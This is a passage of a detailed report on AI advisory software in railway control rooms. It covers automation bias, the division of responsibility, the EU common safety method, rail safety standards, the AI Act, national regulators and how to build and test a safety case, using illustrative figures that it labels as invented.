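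1. User empowerment: AI should complement people's strengths and make up for their limitations, including through the way work is divided.
2. Ongoing capability development: people should stay competent and prepared as AI changes, and not become passive users.
3. Collaborative human-AI teamwork: people and AI should work as an integrated team.
4. Transparency and explainability: users should understand the AI well enough to intervene.
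5. Calibrated trust: users should rely on the AI neither too much nor too little.
6. Ethical awareness: AI should respect social and cultural norms, and organisations should look for bias.
7. Proactive organisational readiness: the organisation and its staff should prepare before the AI arrives.

The principles cover skills and preparation, which screen designers can easily overlook, but they are too general to settle most of the choices in a control room. For example, calibrated trust is a reasonable aim, but a designer can't use it to decide whether to show a confidence rating. The fourth principle could also encourage explanations that merely increase acceptance. The principles have not yet been tested on real rail uses. In 2026 Leach named such testing as the next step and said that RSSB was developing a toolkit for evaluating AI.

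### A panel for trains 567 and 1234

The measures with the most support are early information, checkable facts and a comparison of options. A panel for the conflict at station X could combine them. A warning would appear on the track diagram as soon as the software forecast the conflict, together with the facts about both trains. The options would follow at 09:50, four minutes before the dispatcher had to decide. The figures are illustrative:

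| | 567 overtakes 1234 at X | 1234 stays ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Delay at Y | 567: 3 minutes; 1234: 3 minutes | 567: 11 minutes; 1234: none |
| For | 5 minutes less delay in total | 1234 arrives on time |
| Against | 1234 must wait in the side track | 567 follows a slower train to Y |
| Best choice if | 567 is less than 5.5 minutes late | 567 is more than 5.5 minutes late |
| Track needed at X | Side track: 750 metres; 1234: 620 metres | Main track only |

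Below the table, the panel would show four more items:

- Decide by 09:54, when train 1234 passes the last point at which it can still enter the side track.
- Train positions are 20 seconds old, and the source confirmed the list of closures two minutes ago.
- The length of train 1234 comes from the train company, and nobody has measured it.
- The calculation leaves out crew and vehicle connections.

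The panel would not preselect either option. It would show no confidence percentage, because ADA-PMB does not calculate one for a single pair of trains, and would use red marks only for conditions that rule an option out.

In 30 seconds, a dispatcher could probably check on the main screen how late train 567 is and whether it is still losing time. They could also see whether train 1234 can still reach the side track, whether the side track is empty, and whether 620 metres is plausible for that train. The two totals, 6 and 11 minutes, are easy to add up.

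The same 30 seconds would not be enough to work out the effects on a dozen other trains or find a closure missing from the list. Checking the crew connections would probably take a phone call. A simulator trial could measure how long these checks take and how many planted errors they find.

### Speed and checking

Checking ten recommendations at 30 seconds each takes five minutes in every 20. If telephone calls and other work already fill 17 of those 20 minutes, the dispatcher has time for only six checks. The signaller at Ufton had about ten seconds to spare in 14 minutes, which is not enough for one check. Adding staff helps only if it frees time for checking, for example by having a colleague take the calls. In Skitka's experiment, having a second person watch the same display did not significantly reduce errors.

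More staff can't fully resolve the conflict, because new advice arrives every minute while trains keep moving. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026), a study of TenneT's control room, found that time pressure rises as uncertainty falls, so operators have the least time to question a forecast when it is most reliable. The study therefore proposes different kinds of support for different times. A day ahead, operators would use the software to explore several possible futures. In an emergency, they would tell it which area to concentrate on and get back a single plan. Nobody has yet tested these designs with operators.

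Dispatchers can do some of the checking early, though not a day ahead. Track lengths, closures and crossings under local control change slowly enough to check at the start of a shift and after each update. Only the trains' positions and delays then have to be checked in the last few minutes. The software could also stop showing recommendations that save very little time, which would leave dispatchers fewer to check.

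Major disruption will remain difficult to manage. Ließner, Renold and colleagues (2026) note in *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland* that staff still resolve the dense conflicts it creates largely by hand and under time pressure. If advice arrives during disruption faster than anyone can examine it, the control room needs a rule for which recommendations a dispatcher may accept unchecked. The obvious candidates are recommendations that affect only the order of trains on signalled routes, not those involving track workers or a crossing under local control.

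### Blame without the means to check

Trackopedia reports that with ADA-PMB, the dispatcher or service controller remains responsible for the final decision and the safety check. Critics of such arrangements object that they make one person answerable for the software's mistakes without providing the time or information to find them. If the only record of train 1234's length is wrong, the dispatcher's acceptance adds no protection for the train but leaves the dispatcher open to blame.

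There are good reasons to leave the decision with a person. Somebody must be able to refuse a bad recommendation, and some of the pilots would not have wanted a system that told them where to fly. But having the authority to refuse a bad recommendation does not make a person able to detect one, and Kupfer and colleagues' experiment suggests that stressing responsibility does little to help.

A fairer arrangement would list the kinds of error the software can make, what on the screen would reveal each one, and how long that check takes. If nothing on the screen would reveal an error, the supplier or the infrastructure manager should be responsible for catching it. The system should also record what the panel displayed when the dispatcher pressed "accept", for any later investigation.

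Managers also have to treat dispatchers fairly when they reject advice. If dispatchers have to give a reason every time they reject advice but never when they accept it, accepting becomes the safer choice for them, whatever they were taught in training.

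## What standards and law require before staff rely on the advice

European railway law requires the railway to assess the change it is making and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the railway's argument depends on the dispatcher catching wrong recommendations, the railway must justify that reliance too. The law does not specify how many the dispatcher must catch.

### The common safety method

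*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, which was amended in 2015 and which engineers call the common safety method for risk assessment, sets out the procedure. The regulation covers operational and organisational changes as well as technical ones. DB InfraGO's plan to replace a telephone call with two on-screen acceptances would therefore count as a change even if the software that computes the advice stayed the same.

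The duty falls on the "proposer", normally the infrastructure manager or train company making the change. A manufacturer can be the proposer in some approval procedures, but a railway that buys a dashboard remains responsible for managing the risks its suppliers and their subcontractors introduce. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The proposer decides whether the change affects safety at all. If it doesn't, the procedure ends there.
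2. If it does, the proposer decides by expert judgement whether the change is significant. For an insignificant change, it only has to document its reasons.
3. For a significant change, the proposer defines the system, including its human elements and the assumptions behind the assessment, and enters every reasonably foreseeable hazard in a hazard record.
4. It shows that the risk from each hazard is acceptable.
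5. An independent assessor examines both the process and the results, and writes a report.
6. The proposer declares in writing that all identified hazards are under control.

The infrastructure manager or train company that runs the system must keep the hazard record up to date for as long as the system is in use.

### Is a dashboard a significant change?

The regulation lists six criteria for significance but gives them no weights or scores. Applied to two stages of the German project, they might look like this:

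| Criterion | Advice in a separate window | Acceptance on the main screen |
|---|---|---|
| Worst credible result of a failure, allowing for outside barriers | Mostly delay, worse in degraded operation | The same, but dispatcher and signaller no longer discuss each decision |
| Novelty | New software | New way of working |
| Complexity | One-way supply of data | Two people, two screens and a link to the control system |
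| Ability to monitor and intervene | Staff can compare advice with what happened | Log of acceptances, but missed conflicts remain hard to find |
| Ability to go back | Close the window | Harder once staff rarely use the telephone |
| Earlier changes taken together | First step | The window counts too |

The first criterion helps the supplier of an advisory system, because the proposer may take the interlocking into account. Under the last criterion, a railway that introduces the software in small steps must consider all recent safety-related changes that it judged insignificant. A window, a warning symbol and an "accept" button could therefore be significant together, even if none of them was on its own.

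The proposer itself decides whether a change is significant, and the regulation requires an independent assessor only for changes that the proposer has judged significant. This is the weak point, because a railway that wants to introduce a dashboard quickly has a reason to decide that the change is not significant. The national safety authority does oversee how infrastructure managers and train companies apply the method, and both must summarise their decisions on significance in their annual safety reports.

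### Three ways to accept a risk

The proposer can show that a risk is acceptable by following a code of practice, comparing the system with one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. The assessor is not allowed to dictate which method the proposer uses.

A code of practice is a set of written rules, widely recognised in the railway industry, that controls a particular hazard. Once the proposer applies it correctly, the risk counts as acceptable without further analysis. This approach suits well-understood hazards such as electrical interference with the interlocking. A suitable code for over-reliance is much harder to identify. RSSB's seven human factors principles, for example, are too general to control the hazard of a dispatcher accepting a diversion over a crossing under local control.

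A comparison needs a reference system with a proven, acceptable safety level and similar functions, interfaces and operating conditions. The Frankfurt pilot would be a doubtful reference for Munich–Lindau, where on some sections the signaller judges the advice alone. British automatic route setting has been used for decades, but it carries out its decisions without presenting them for approval. Where the new system differs from the reference, the proposer must show that it is at least as safe.

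For many hazards of an advisory system, that leaves explicit estimation, which may be numerical, qualitative or both. The lack of experiments with railway staff is then a legal difficulty as well as a scientific one, because the regulation requires that minor changes in the assumptions do not produce significantly different safety requirements. If an analyst assumes that dispatchers stop 99% of wrong recommendations and the true figure is 95%, five times as many get through than assumed. An estimate that depends heavily on that percentage is unlikely to be robust enough without measurements to support it.

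The assessor must meet criteria for competence and independence, but may belong to the railway's own organisation. The proposer can disagree with the assessor's report as long as it justifies and documents the disagreement, so the assessor provides a second opinion and does not approve the change.

An assessment accepted in one country can carry over to another only if the railway there will use the system under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions. A German assessment based on having both a dispatcher and a signaller would not carry over to a control room where one person does both jobs.

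### Design targets for technical failures

The 2015 amendment sets numerical targets for failures of technical systems. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and kills several, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure occurs at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour, the strict end of SIL 4. If the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one, the target is 10⁻⁷ per operating hour, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. That is about one failure in 1,140 years of continuous operation.

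"Directly" means that no additional failure has to occur. On a signalled route, a recommendation that would bring two trains into conflict does not meet that condition, because the interlocking would also have to fail. The proposer may then use a less demanding target if it can show that barriers outside the system provide the same level of safety.

These barriers may be technical, operational or organisational. A dispatcher's check can therefore count as a barrier around a technical system, even though the regulation excludes human operators from its definition of such a system. How much credit the check deserves remains an open question.

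Suppose the software makes one wrong recommendation per eight-hour shift, and one in 10,000 of these would send a train over an attended crossing without a warning to the attendant. These dangerous recommendations would occur at a rate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the dispatcher is the only barrier and stops nine out of ten, the remaining rate is 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than 12 times the 10⁻⁷ target. The dispatcher would have to miss no more than one in 125 to meet the target. If separate software also blocked all but one in 1,000, the rate would be well below the target even with a dispatcher who stopped only nine out of ten, provided that the two barriers did not fail for the same reason.

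The figures are invented, and most trains that crossed in this way would not hit anyone. But the figures show why an automatic check for a known hazard can be far more useful than reminding staff again to be careful.

The targets are also poorly suited to the errors that matter most in dispatching software. A missing crossing status or a badly chosen weight is a systematic fault, which produces the same wrong answer whenever the same conditions recur. A failure rate measured on a quiet line cannot rule out such faults. The regulation requires that they be addressed through suitable safety and quality processes from recognised standards.

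### EN 50126, EN 50129 and EN 50716

Three European standards set out most of those processes. EN 50126 covers a railway system from first concept to removal from service and explains how engineers derive safety requirements and SILs from hazards. EN 50129 covers safety-related electronic systems for signalling and the evidence a developer needs to have one accepted. EN 50716, published in 2023, covers software development. It replaced EN 50128, which covered signalling software, and EN 50657, which covered software on trains.

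The 2011 edition of EN 50128 listed "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of software architecture techniques and marked it "not recommended" for SIL 1 to SIL 4. The entry covered software that uses AI to correct faults while it is running, not every use of a learned model. Developers could still use the technique, but they had to justify it. For software below SIL 1, the standard made no recommendation either way. It therefore did not ban AI, although people often cite it as having done so.

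EN 50716 gives developers no recognised method for showing that a trained model meets SIL 1 or higher. Under the standard, engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement into the design and code, and test the software against those requirements. They can do this for the program that runs a neural network, but not for the millions of learned numbers that determine the network's output.

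An optimiser such as ADA-PMB fits the standards better, since engineers can specify its constraints and check each plan against them. Its commercial solver is still an obstacle to a high safety integrity level (SIL), because developers need more evidence for bought-in software at higher SILs, and the supplier may not provide it.

A supplier therefore has two reasons to assign a dashboard basic integrity or a low SIL. Other barriers protect against the software's errors, and a higher level would make it difficult to use a learned model or a commercial solver and expensive to update the software often.

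Only the first reason concerns safety, and the second can distort it. A team that knows it cannot reach SIL 2 may be tempted to assume whatever level of dispatcher reliability would make basic integrity sufficient. An assessor can guard against this by asking for the hazard analysis to be finished before the supplier chooses the software, or by checking whether the assumed reliability has a basis outside the calculation that uses it.

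### How the EU AI Act treats a railway dashboard

The AI Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) reserves most of its requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use (Annex III) or its connection with a regulated product (Annex I).

Annex III includes safety components used to run critical infrastructure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists six cases: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Rail is not among them. Software that helps manage road traffic could therefore be high-risk under Annex III, while similar software in a railway control room is not.

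Under Annex I of the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by one of the listed laws and needs a third-party conformity assessment. Directive (EU) 2016/797 on rail interoperability is listed in Section B, which is for sectors with their own approval systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, limits which of its provisions apply directly to high-risk systems under Section B. Besides the classification rule, these are mainly a new article on testing in real-world conditions and a group of articles that amend other laws.

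UNIFE (2025), the association of European rail suppliers, complains that this arrangement leaves out metros and trams because the interoperability specifications don't cover them. A metro's dashboard would need a separate analysis under any other product law that applied to it.

A main-line dashboard is a safety component only if it meets one of the definition's two alternative tests. The first is whether its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. The 2026 amendment clarifies that software intended solely to assist users or optimise performance does not qualify, and ADA-PMB, which is meant to reduce delay, seems to fit that description.

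The second alternative covers any component whose failure endangers people, whatever its purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. This software is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. Software that optimises the heating schedule is not a safety component, because its failure would only leave people cold or with a higher bill. The Commission published the draft before the July amendment, but the amendment hardly changed the wording of this alternative.

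Advice about the order of trains on signalled routes resembles the heating schedule, while advice that could send a train over a crossing under local control is closer to the gas appliance. A supplier could strengthen its case for the lower classification by making the software withhold the second kind of advice.

Even then, a dashboard must meet two further conditions to be high-risk, and both are open to argument. The Act applies only to software that meets its definition of AI, which UNIFE considers too broad because it could include conventional rule-based control. The product must also need a third-party assessment. Trackside signalling does, but the interoperability directive treats traffic management largely as a matter of operation, and a stand-alone dashboard may well not need one. Many dashboards are therefore probably not high-risk under the Act, though a supplier who integrates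 one into a signalling product should not assume so.

### Human oversight and the dates

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, particularly if the systems make recommendations. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

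Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies directly to a main-line railway dashboard, even a high-risk one. According to the 2026 amendment, the laws for Section B sectors will "in due course" incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, so rail law should come to include the requirements of Article 14. Article 26 is outside that range, so rail law may not include its duty to assign trained people with enough authority, although a railway's own safety management system should already cover competence.

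The Act's rule on AI literacy requires organisations to take measures to support the AI knowledge of staff who use AI systems, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Oddly, if read literally, the rule covers a dashboard that is an AI system but not high-risk, while leaving out a high-risk one in Section B.

The 2026 amendment also moved the main dates. The rules for high-risk systems under Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those under Annex I from 2 August 2028. For main-line rail, the classification rule takes effect on the second date, but the requirements depend on changes to rail law, and the amendment gives no date for those changes.

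Member states may allow real-world tests of high-risk systems in Section B sectors if they first adopt a framework with safeguards and notify the Commission. National authorities are still working out their roles. Ireland's rail regulator, the CRR, describes itself in *Artificial Intelligence* as the authority under the Act for cableways and is preparing for possible responsibilities in rail.

### Britain

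The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail safety regulator, wants railways to manage digital risks, including those of AI, within their existing safety management systems and in the same way as any other risk. It set out this approach in its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026), a response to a request from three government ministers. ORR does not see its role as regulating AI itself, and Britain is not introducing separate rules for AI on the railway.

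In Britain, the main legal basis is the 2006 safety regulations known as ROGS, together with the common safety method, which the country kept after leaving the EU. A British control room that introduces a recommendation system therefore has to decide whether the change is significant, just as a German one does.

ORR's plan contains six actions, of which four could affect an advisory system:

| Action | Due |
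|---|---|
| Strategy and guidance on the safety risks of digital systems | July to September 2026 |
| Updated guidance on applying ROGS and the common safety method to digital technology, including AI | October to December 2026 |
| Report on the use of AI in the authorisation process | January to March 2027 |
| Report on sandboxes and other new regulatory methods | January to March 2027 |

The second action follows a review of ROGS, which found that few people in the industry knew about the existing standards and guidance. This action could help control rooms the most, especially if the guidance explains when advisory software makes a change significant and what evidence a railway needs for a human barrier. The report on authorisation will instead consider AI that applicants and assessors use to prepare or check evidence, which could eventually include evidence for another AI system.

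A month earlier, Network Rail's *Railway sets course for AI on journey to Great British Railways* (2026) announced the industry's *Artificial Intelligence in Rail Action Plan*. GBRX, the railway's strategic technology body, led the plan's development. One of the plan's first projects, "train service recovery", will use AI to predict the knock-on effects of disruption and improve the response. The project is close to what ADA-PMB does, but it is for the disrupted conditions in which the signalling offers least protection.

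ORR interprets the industry plan as meaning that AI does not need wholly new assurance methods. That is reasonable for the procedure, since hazard records and independent assessment work for any technology, but less convincing for the evidence, because existing methods provide no accepted measure of over-reliance. *Command, controlling and signalling* lists operator workload and workstation layout, which both affect over-reliance, among the issues ORR already monitors as Network Rail moves signallers into large operating centres.

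### The United States and China

In the United States, the Federal Railroad Administration regulates train control through Part 236 of its safety rules. A railroad must submit a safety plan for a new computer-based train control system. This requirement does not cover existing computer-aided dispatching systems, but it does cover any component of one that performs a safety-critical function in a new train control system or affects that system's safety.

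The boundary resembles the European distinction between advice and protection but can fall in a different place. On American lines without signals, the dispatcher's authority is the permission to move. Software that proposes these authorities affects train movement much more directly than software that proposes which of two trains should go first through an interlocking.

An appendix to Part 236 also requires designers to address over-reliance and reduced awareness. They must give operators active tasks, feedback on their actions and information about what the automatic functions are doing. This is more specific than anything in the European common safety method, but it applies to products covered by the train control rules, so a purely advisory dispatching tool might not be subject to it. A separate federal rule from 2024 requires railroads to certify that their dispatchers are competent,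 but it does not address the quality of the advice they receive.

China's current policy mainly aims to expand the use of AI. In August, 安 (2026) reported in *人工智能+铁路应用场景，国家铁路局有新动作* that the National Railway Administration plans to issue guiding opinions on "AI + railway" and a five-year plan for railway innovation. The administration also wants shared data sets, a centre for pilot testing and stronger safeguards for new technology.

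Officials' safety example was a monitoring system that uses video and radar to detect people and objects on high-speed lines. It has 56,000 cameras and had dealt with nearly 310,000 valid alarms by April 2026. Staff can verify an alarm about a person on the track more easily than a recommendation about train order, because they can look at the picture. The announcement included no approval test for dispatching advice.

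### Who is responsible when accepted advice is wrong

Suppose a dispatcher accepts a recommended diversion, the train passes over a crossing that is under local control and has its barriers raised, and somebody dies. Several kinds of responsibility arise, and the dispatcher's acceptance of the recommendation does not determine who bears any of them.

The proposer, usually the infrastructure manager, is responsible for assessing the risk. It may assign safety requirements to other parties, but the common safety method limits those requirements to matters within each party's responsibility and control. A supplier can therefore be responsible for the software's check on crossings, but not for a crossing status that the railway never sent.

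The method leaves compensation to national law. Injured passengers or relatives will normally claim against a railway company, which may then try to recover the money from the supplier. *Track changes* (2026), a review by the British law firm Stephenson Harwood, treats liability for an AI system's rerouting decision as an open question that contracts need to address. A contract that only describes the software as "advisory" would leave much of the question open, because the parties could still disagree about whether the supplier should have blocked the rerouting.

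The EU's new product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product, which makes it easier to claim directly from a software supplier. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person still has to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, which would be difficult if the software had calculated correctly from wrong data.

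The likely division therefore depends on the cause:

| What went wrong | Who would probably have to answer for it |
|---|---|
| The railway failed to enter the crossing's status | Infrastructure manager |
| The software ignored a status it had received | Infrastructure manager towards the regulator; supplier under the contract or product law |
| The screen showed a clear warning and the dispatcher had time to read it | Employer, and possibly the dispatcher |
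| The dispatcher had ten seconds and five other calls | Employer, for the staffing and the design of the work |

Staff can also be prosecuted. After two trains collided head-on near Bad Aibling in Bavaria in 2016, killing 12 people, a German court sentenced the signaller to three and a half years in prison. He had been playing a game on his phone and had let both trains onto the same single track. No advisory software was involved, and his conduct was much worse than accepting a plausible recommendation during a busy shift. But the case shows that a railway cannot take over an employee's criminal responsibility by contract.

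## How the safety case is built and tested

The safety case has to show who should stop a wrong recommendation before anybody relies on the software. A court will ask the same question if a wrong recommendation contributes to a death. Engineers often set out the safety case as a tree, with one broad claim at the top, narrower claims below that together support it, and evidence at the end of each branch.

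### The argument as a tree

The top claim has to specify a particular use, because advice that is safe in one control room may be dangerous in another. For an assistant like ADA-PMB, the claim might be that dispatchers and signallers in one area can use its advice on train order and track choice on signalled routes without unacceptable risk. This excludes level crossings under local control, tracks where people are working, wrong-direction movements and movements past red signals. The exclusion is effective in practice only if the software cannot display advice for those situations.

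The next level lists three hazards: wrong, late and missing advice. Wrong advice might send train 567 over a crossing where an attendant is working the barriers by hand. Late advice might reach the signaller after 09:54, when train 1234 has passed the last point where it can enter the side track. If advice is missing because the solver ran out of time, the dispatcher might take the empty window to mean there is no conflict.

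Five claims then have to cover all of these hazards between them:

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Positions, lengths, closures and crossing states are accurate and recent | Comparison with trackside measurements, and a trace of each item to its origin | One wrong entry feeds both the software and the dispatcher's screen |
| Algorithm | Every displayed plan obeys the safety rules, and expired advice disappears | Replayed days, live trials, a separate rule check | A displayed plan breaks a rule |
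| Interface | Staff can see the relevant facts, their age and the reason for an empty window | Simulator tests with faults in the data and the solver | Staff read "no answer" as "no conflict" |
| Staff | Staff catch a stated share of the errors that the screen reveals | Planted errors under a normal workload | Staff miss more than the argument assumes |
| Signalling | The interlocking and train protection stop the errors assigned to them | Existing approvals, and a list of what they do not check | Advice leads to a movement under spoken authority |

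The last column is there because a team that looks only for supporting evidence will nearly always find some. The branches also depend on one another in ways the drawing may not show. A dispatcher can't catch an error that isn't visible on the screen, so the claim about staff fails whenever the claims about data and interface fail.

### What methods for machine learning add

Most of this tree would be familiar to a railway assessor. A learned component needs an extra branch because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a process and a set of reusable argument patterns for that branch. The six stages of the process are scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment.

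For a learned forecast of running times, like the one RISE feeds into its optimiser, the team would first work out from the hazards how accurate the forecast has to be, perhaps within one minute in 95% of cases, for every line and type of train. It would then show that the training data include freight trains, snow and the current timetable, test the model on days left out of the training data, and confirm that the installed model behaves like the tested one. A conventional railway safety case traces written requirements into code and has no real counterpart to the argument about training data.

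*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) works through the whole process for a component that detects pedestrians for a car's automatic emergency brake. Even for this single, well-defined function, the process yields 34 items of safety evidence.

Another method begins with known weaknesses of AI. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) turns each weakness into goals, then into requirements that engineers can verify, and finally into measures that supply the evidence. It uses a driverless regional train as its example and works through inaccurate labels, problems with synthetic data and lack of robustness. Inaccurate labels are also a concern in control rooms where busy dispatchers enter the causes of delays by hand, as in Denmark, because a model trained on those entries will learn the mistakes in them. A requirement for robustness might be that a 30-second error in a train's reported position never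 shifts its forecast by more than a minute.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) examines the moment when software hands over to a person, which neither method above covers in detail. Its example is an imaginary airport where software recommends a new landing sequence after an unplanned request to land. The analysts draw the activities in order, identify each exchange between human and machine, apply a list of generic failures to it, and trace the effects and causes. One cause they find is instability, where small changes in the input keep altering the recommended sequence.

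If train 567 hovered around 5.5 minutes late, the advised order of trains 567 and 1234 could reverse every minute, and the dispatcher might accept one order while the signaller was looking at the other. A simple remedy is to keep the existing advice unless the alternative saves at least a minute.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that AMLAS addresses offline supervised learning, so it does not cover a system that learns by trial and error in a simulator or keeps learning in service. For ADA-PMB, whose learned part only gives the solver hints, the extra branch would be short. None of the assurance methods can predict how many wrong recommendations a railway's dispatchers will miss.

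### A risk calculation with invented figures

A rough estimate of the risk from wrong advice multiplies four figures:

rate of advice × share wrong × share that could cause harm despite the signalling × chance that staff miss it

Suppose a control room has ten desks, staffed day and night, each receiving 50 recommendations in an eight-hour shift. Of these recommendations, 2% are wrong, and one in 10,000 of the wrong ones could cause harm despite the signalling. These figures are invented.

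| Per year | Staff miss 1 in 10 | Staff miss 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 547,500 | 547,500 |
| Wrong | 10,950 | 10,950 |
| Could cause harm despite the signalling | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Accepted because staff miss the error | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Average interval | About 9 years | Just under 2 years |

Most of these cases would not end in an accident, because somebody would also have to be in the train's path. But the interval depends heavily on the miss rate, and research on AI advice supports both values. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes when checking court rulings against parties who had not responded. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which it had low confidence. When the model was wrong, they adopted its suggestion 61%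 of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so a railway can't safely use either figure.

The third factor, the share of wrong recommendations that could cause harm, is at least as uncertain. If it is one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the interval in the better column falls from nine years to 11 months. This share has to come from the hazard list and from checking thousands of past recommendations against it, since punctuality records don't show it.

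The formula also leaves out cases where the software should give advice but doesn't. For that hazard, the analyst needs the number of real conflicts, the share the software fails to report, and the chance that staff miss those conflicts too.

### Why the human check is not independent

The share of hazards that both the dispatcher and the software miss can be estimated by multiplying their miss rates only if the hazards one misses are no harder than average for the other. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) relies on this assumption when it calculates that a researcher who finds 80% of laboratory hazards and an AI assistant that finds 70% would together miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3).

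Suppose the software and the dispatcher each overlook one closed track in 100. If their failures were independent, both would overlook the same closure once in 10,000 cases. But if half of each one's failures happen because nobody entered the closure in the database they both use, both would overlook about one closure in 200, which is 50 times as many.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, express this as an extra term. They studied people who look for cancer in X-ray films with a tool that marks suspicious areas. The chance that both overlook a sign of cancer is:

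P(both miss) = P(tool misses) × P(person misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the cases that are hard for the tool are also hard for the person. It is zero if there is no connection, and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the closed-tracks example, it is about 49 times the product.

Shared data are only one source of covariance between human and AI errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a study of breast screening in which growths that radiologists found difficult to diagnose were also difficult for AI. Similarly, a dispatcher and an optimiser may both perform poorly when a train fails in a crowded station, even if all the data are correct.

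The advice itself also links the human's judgement to the system's. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes the standard assumption of independence as an idealised setting in which neither side sees the other's output before forming its judgement. This assumption does not fit a dispatcher who reads the recommendation first. Asking people to look at the evidence before the advice should help, but Strigini and colleagues doubted that users would reliably keep to that order.

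For the safety case, it is better to measure how the person and software perform together than to calculate their joint performance from separate tests. If the argument needs an independent check, the person doing it needs another source of information, such as a signaller who can see the side track.

### Thirty million hours without a failure

A supplier might hope to avoid all this by testing the software until nobody could doubt it. The arithmetic is discouraging. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

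(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons when there are more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can't rule out a risk of 3%.

For a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the rule requires about 30 million failure-free hours. One desk would take more than 3,400 years to collect them, and 100 desks would take 34 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at the levels that life-critical software requires.

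Even a supplier with enough trial hours may not be able to use them as evidence. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the trial must detect every failure and that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as those in the trial. A new timetable or a move from Frankfurt to Munich would break the second condition. They also describe a developer who had assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

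Simulation can generate millions of test hours cheaply. But Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that confidence in the results then depends on the test equipment and on whatever decides which results count as correct. If the simulator's track model has the same gap as the software's, the simulator will score wrong advice as right.

Evidence from before the trial can reduce the number of hours. For self-driving cars, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, with confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits this belief. If n hours pass without failure, the confidence that the true rate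 is below a limit p is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the system meets a failure-rate goal of 10⁻⁸ per hour needs about 8.3 million failure-free hours to reach 95% confidence that it meets the limit of 10⁻⁷. That is far fewer hours than the assessor would need without the initial confidence, but it is still about 950 years at one desk. An assessor who started with 95% confidence would need no trial, so the argument then depends on what justifies the initial confidence.

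By the same rule, modest claims need far less testing. If dispatchers catch all 30 planted errors, the upper bound on their miss rate is about 10%. The earlier example needed a miss rate of one in 125 to meet the legal target, and showing that would take about 375 planted errors without a miss.

### A small claim and a separate rule check

The safety case usually claims very little about the advice itself. It assumes the software could recommend anything, so a small, separate program checks each recommendation before it reaches the screen. This program withholds advice that would use a closed track, pass people at work, cross a road under local control or put a train where it does not fit, and it removes advice that has expired.

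Each of these rules is short enough for engineers to specify and verify by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that a simple subsystem that brings a self-driving car to a safe stop may need no machine learning. But the check must get its data by a separate path. It could read the state of a crossing like Ufton from the signalling centre's computer instead of the dispatching database.

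Writing a second program separately does not ensure that it fails independently of the first, because its programmers may find the same cases difficult. Butler and Finelli also questioned the assumption of independence. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how to avoid relying on it when a complex system is paired with a very simple one. The calculation multiplies the complex system's failure rate by the probability that the simple system contains any fault. A simple system with no fault stops every dangerous recommendation, however difficult the case, and the calculation assumes that a faulty one never works.

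In the hypothetical control room, the software makes 1.1 recommendations a year that could cause harm. If the assessor puts the probability of any fault in the rule check or its data at one in 100, about 0.011 of these would get through each year, or one every 91 years, even if staff caught none. Without the check, one would get through about every nine years if staff caught nine out of ten.

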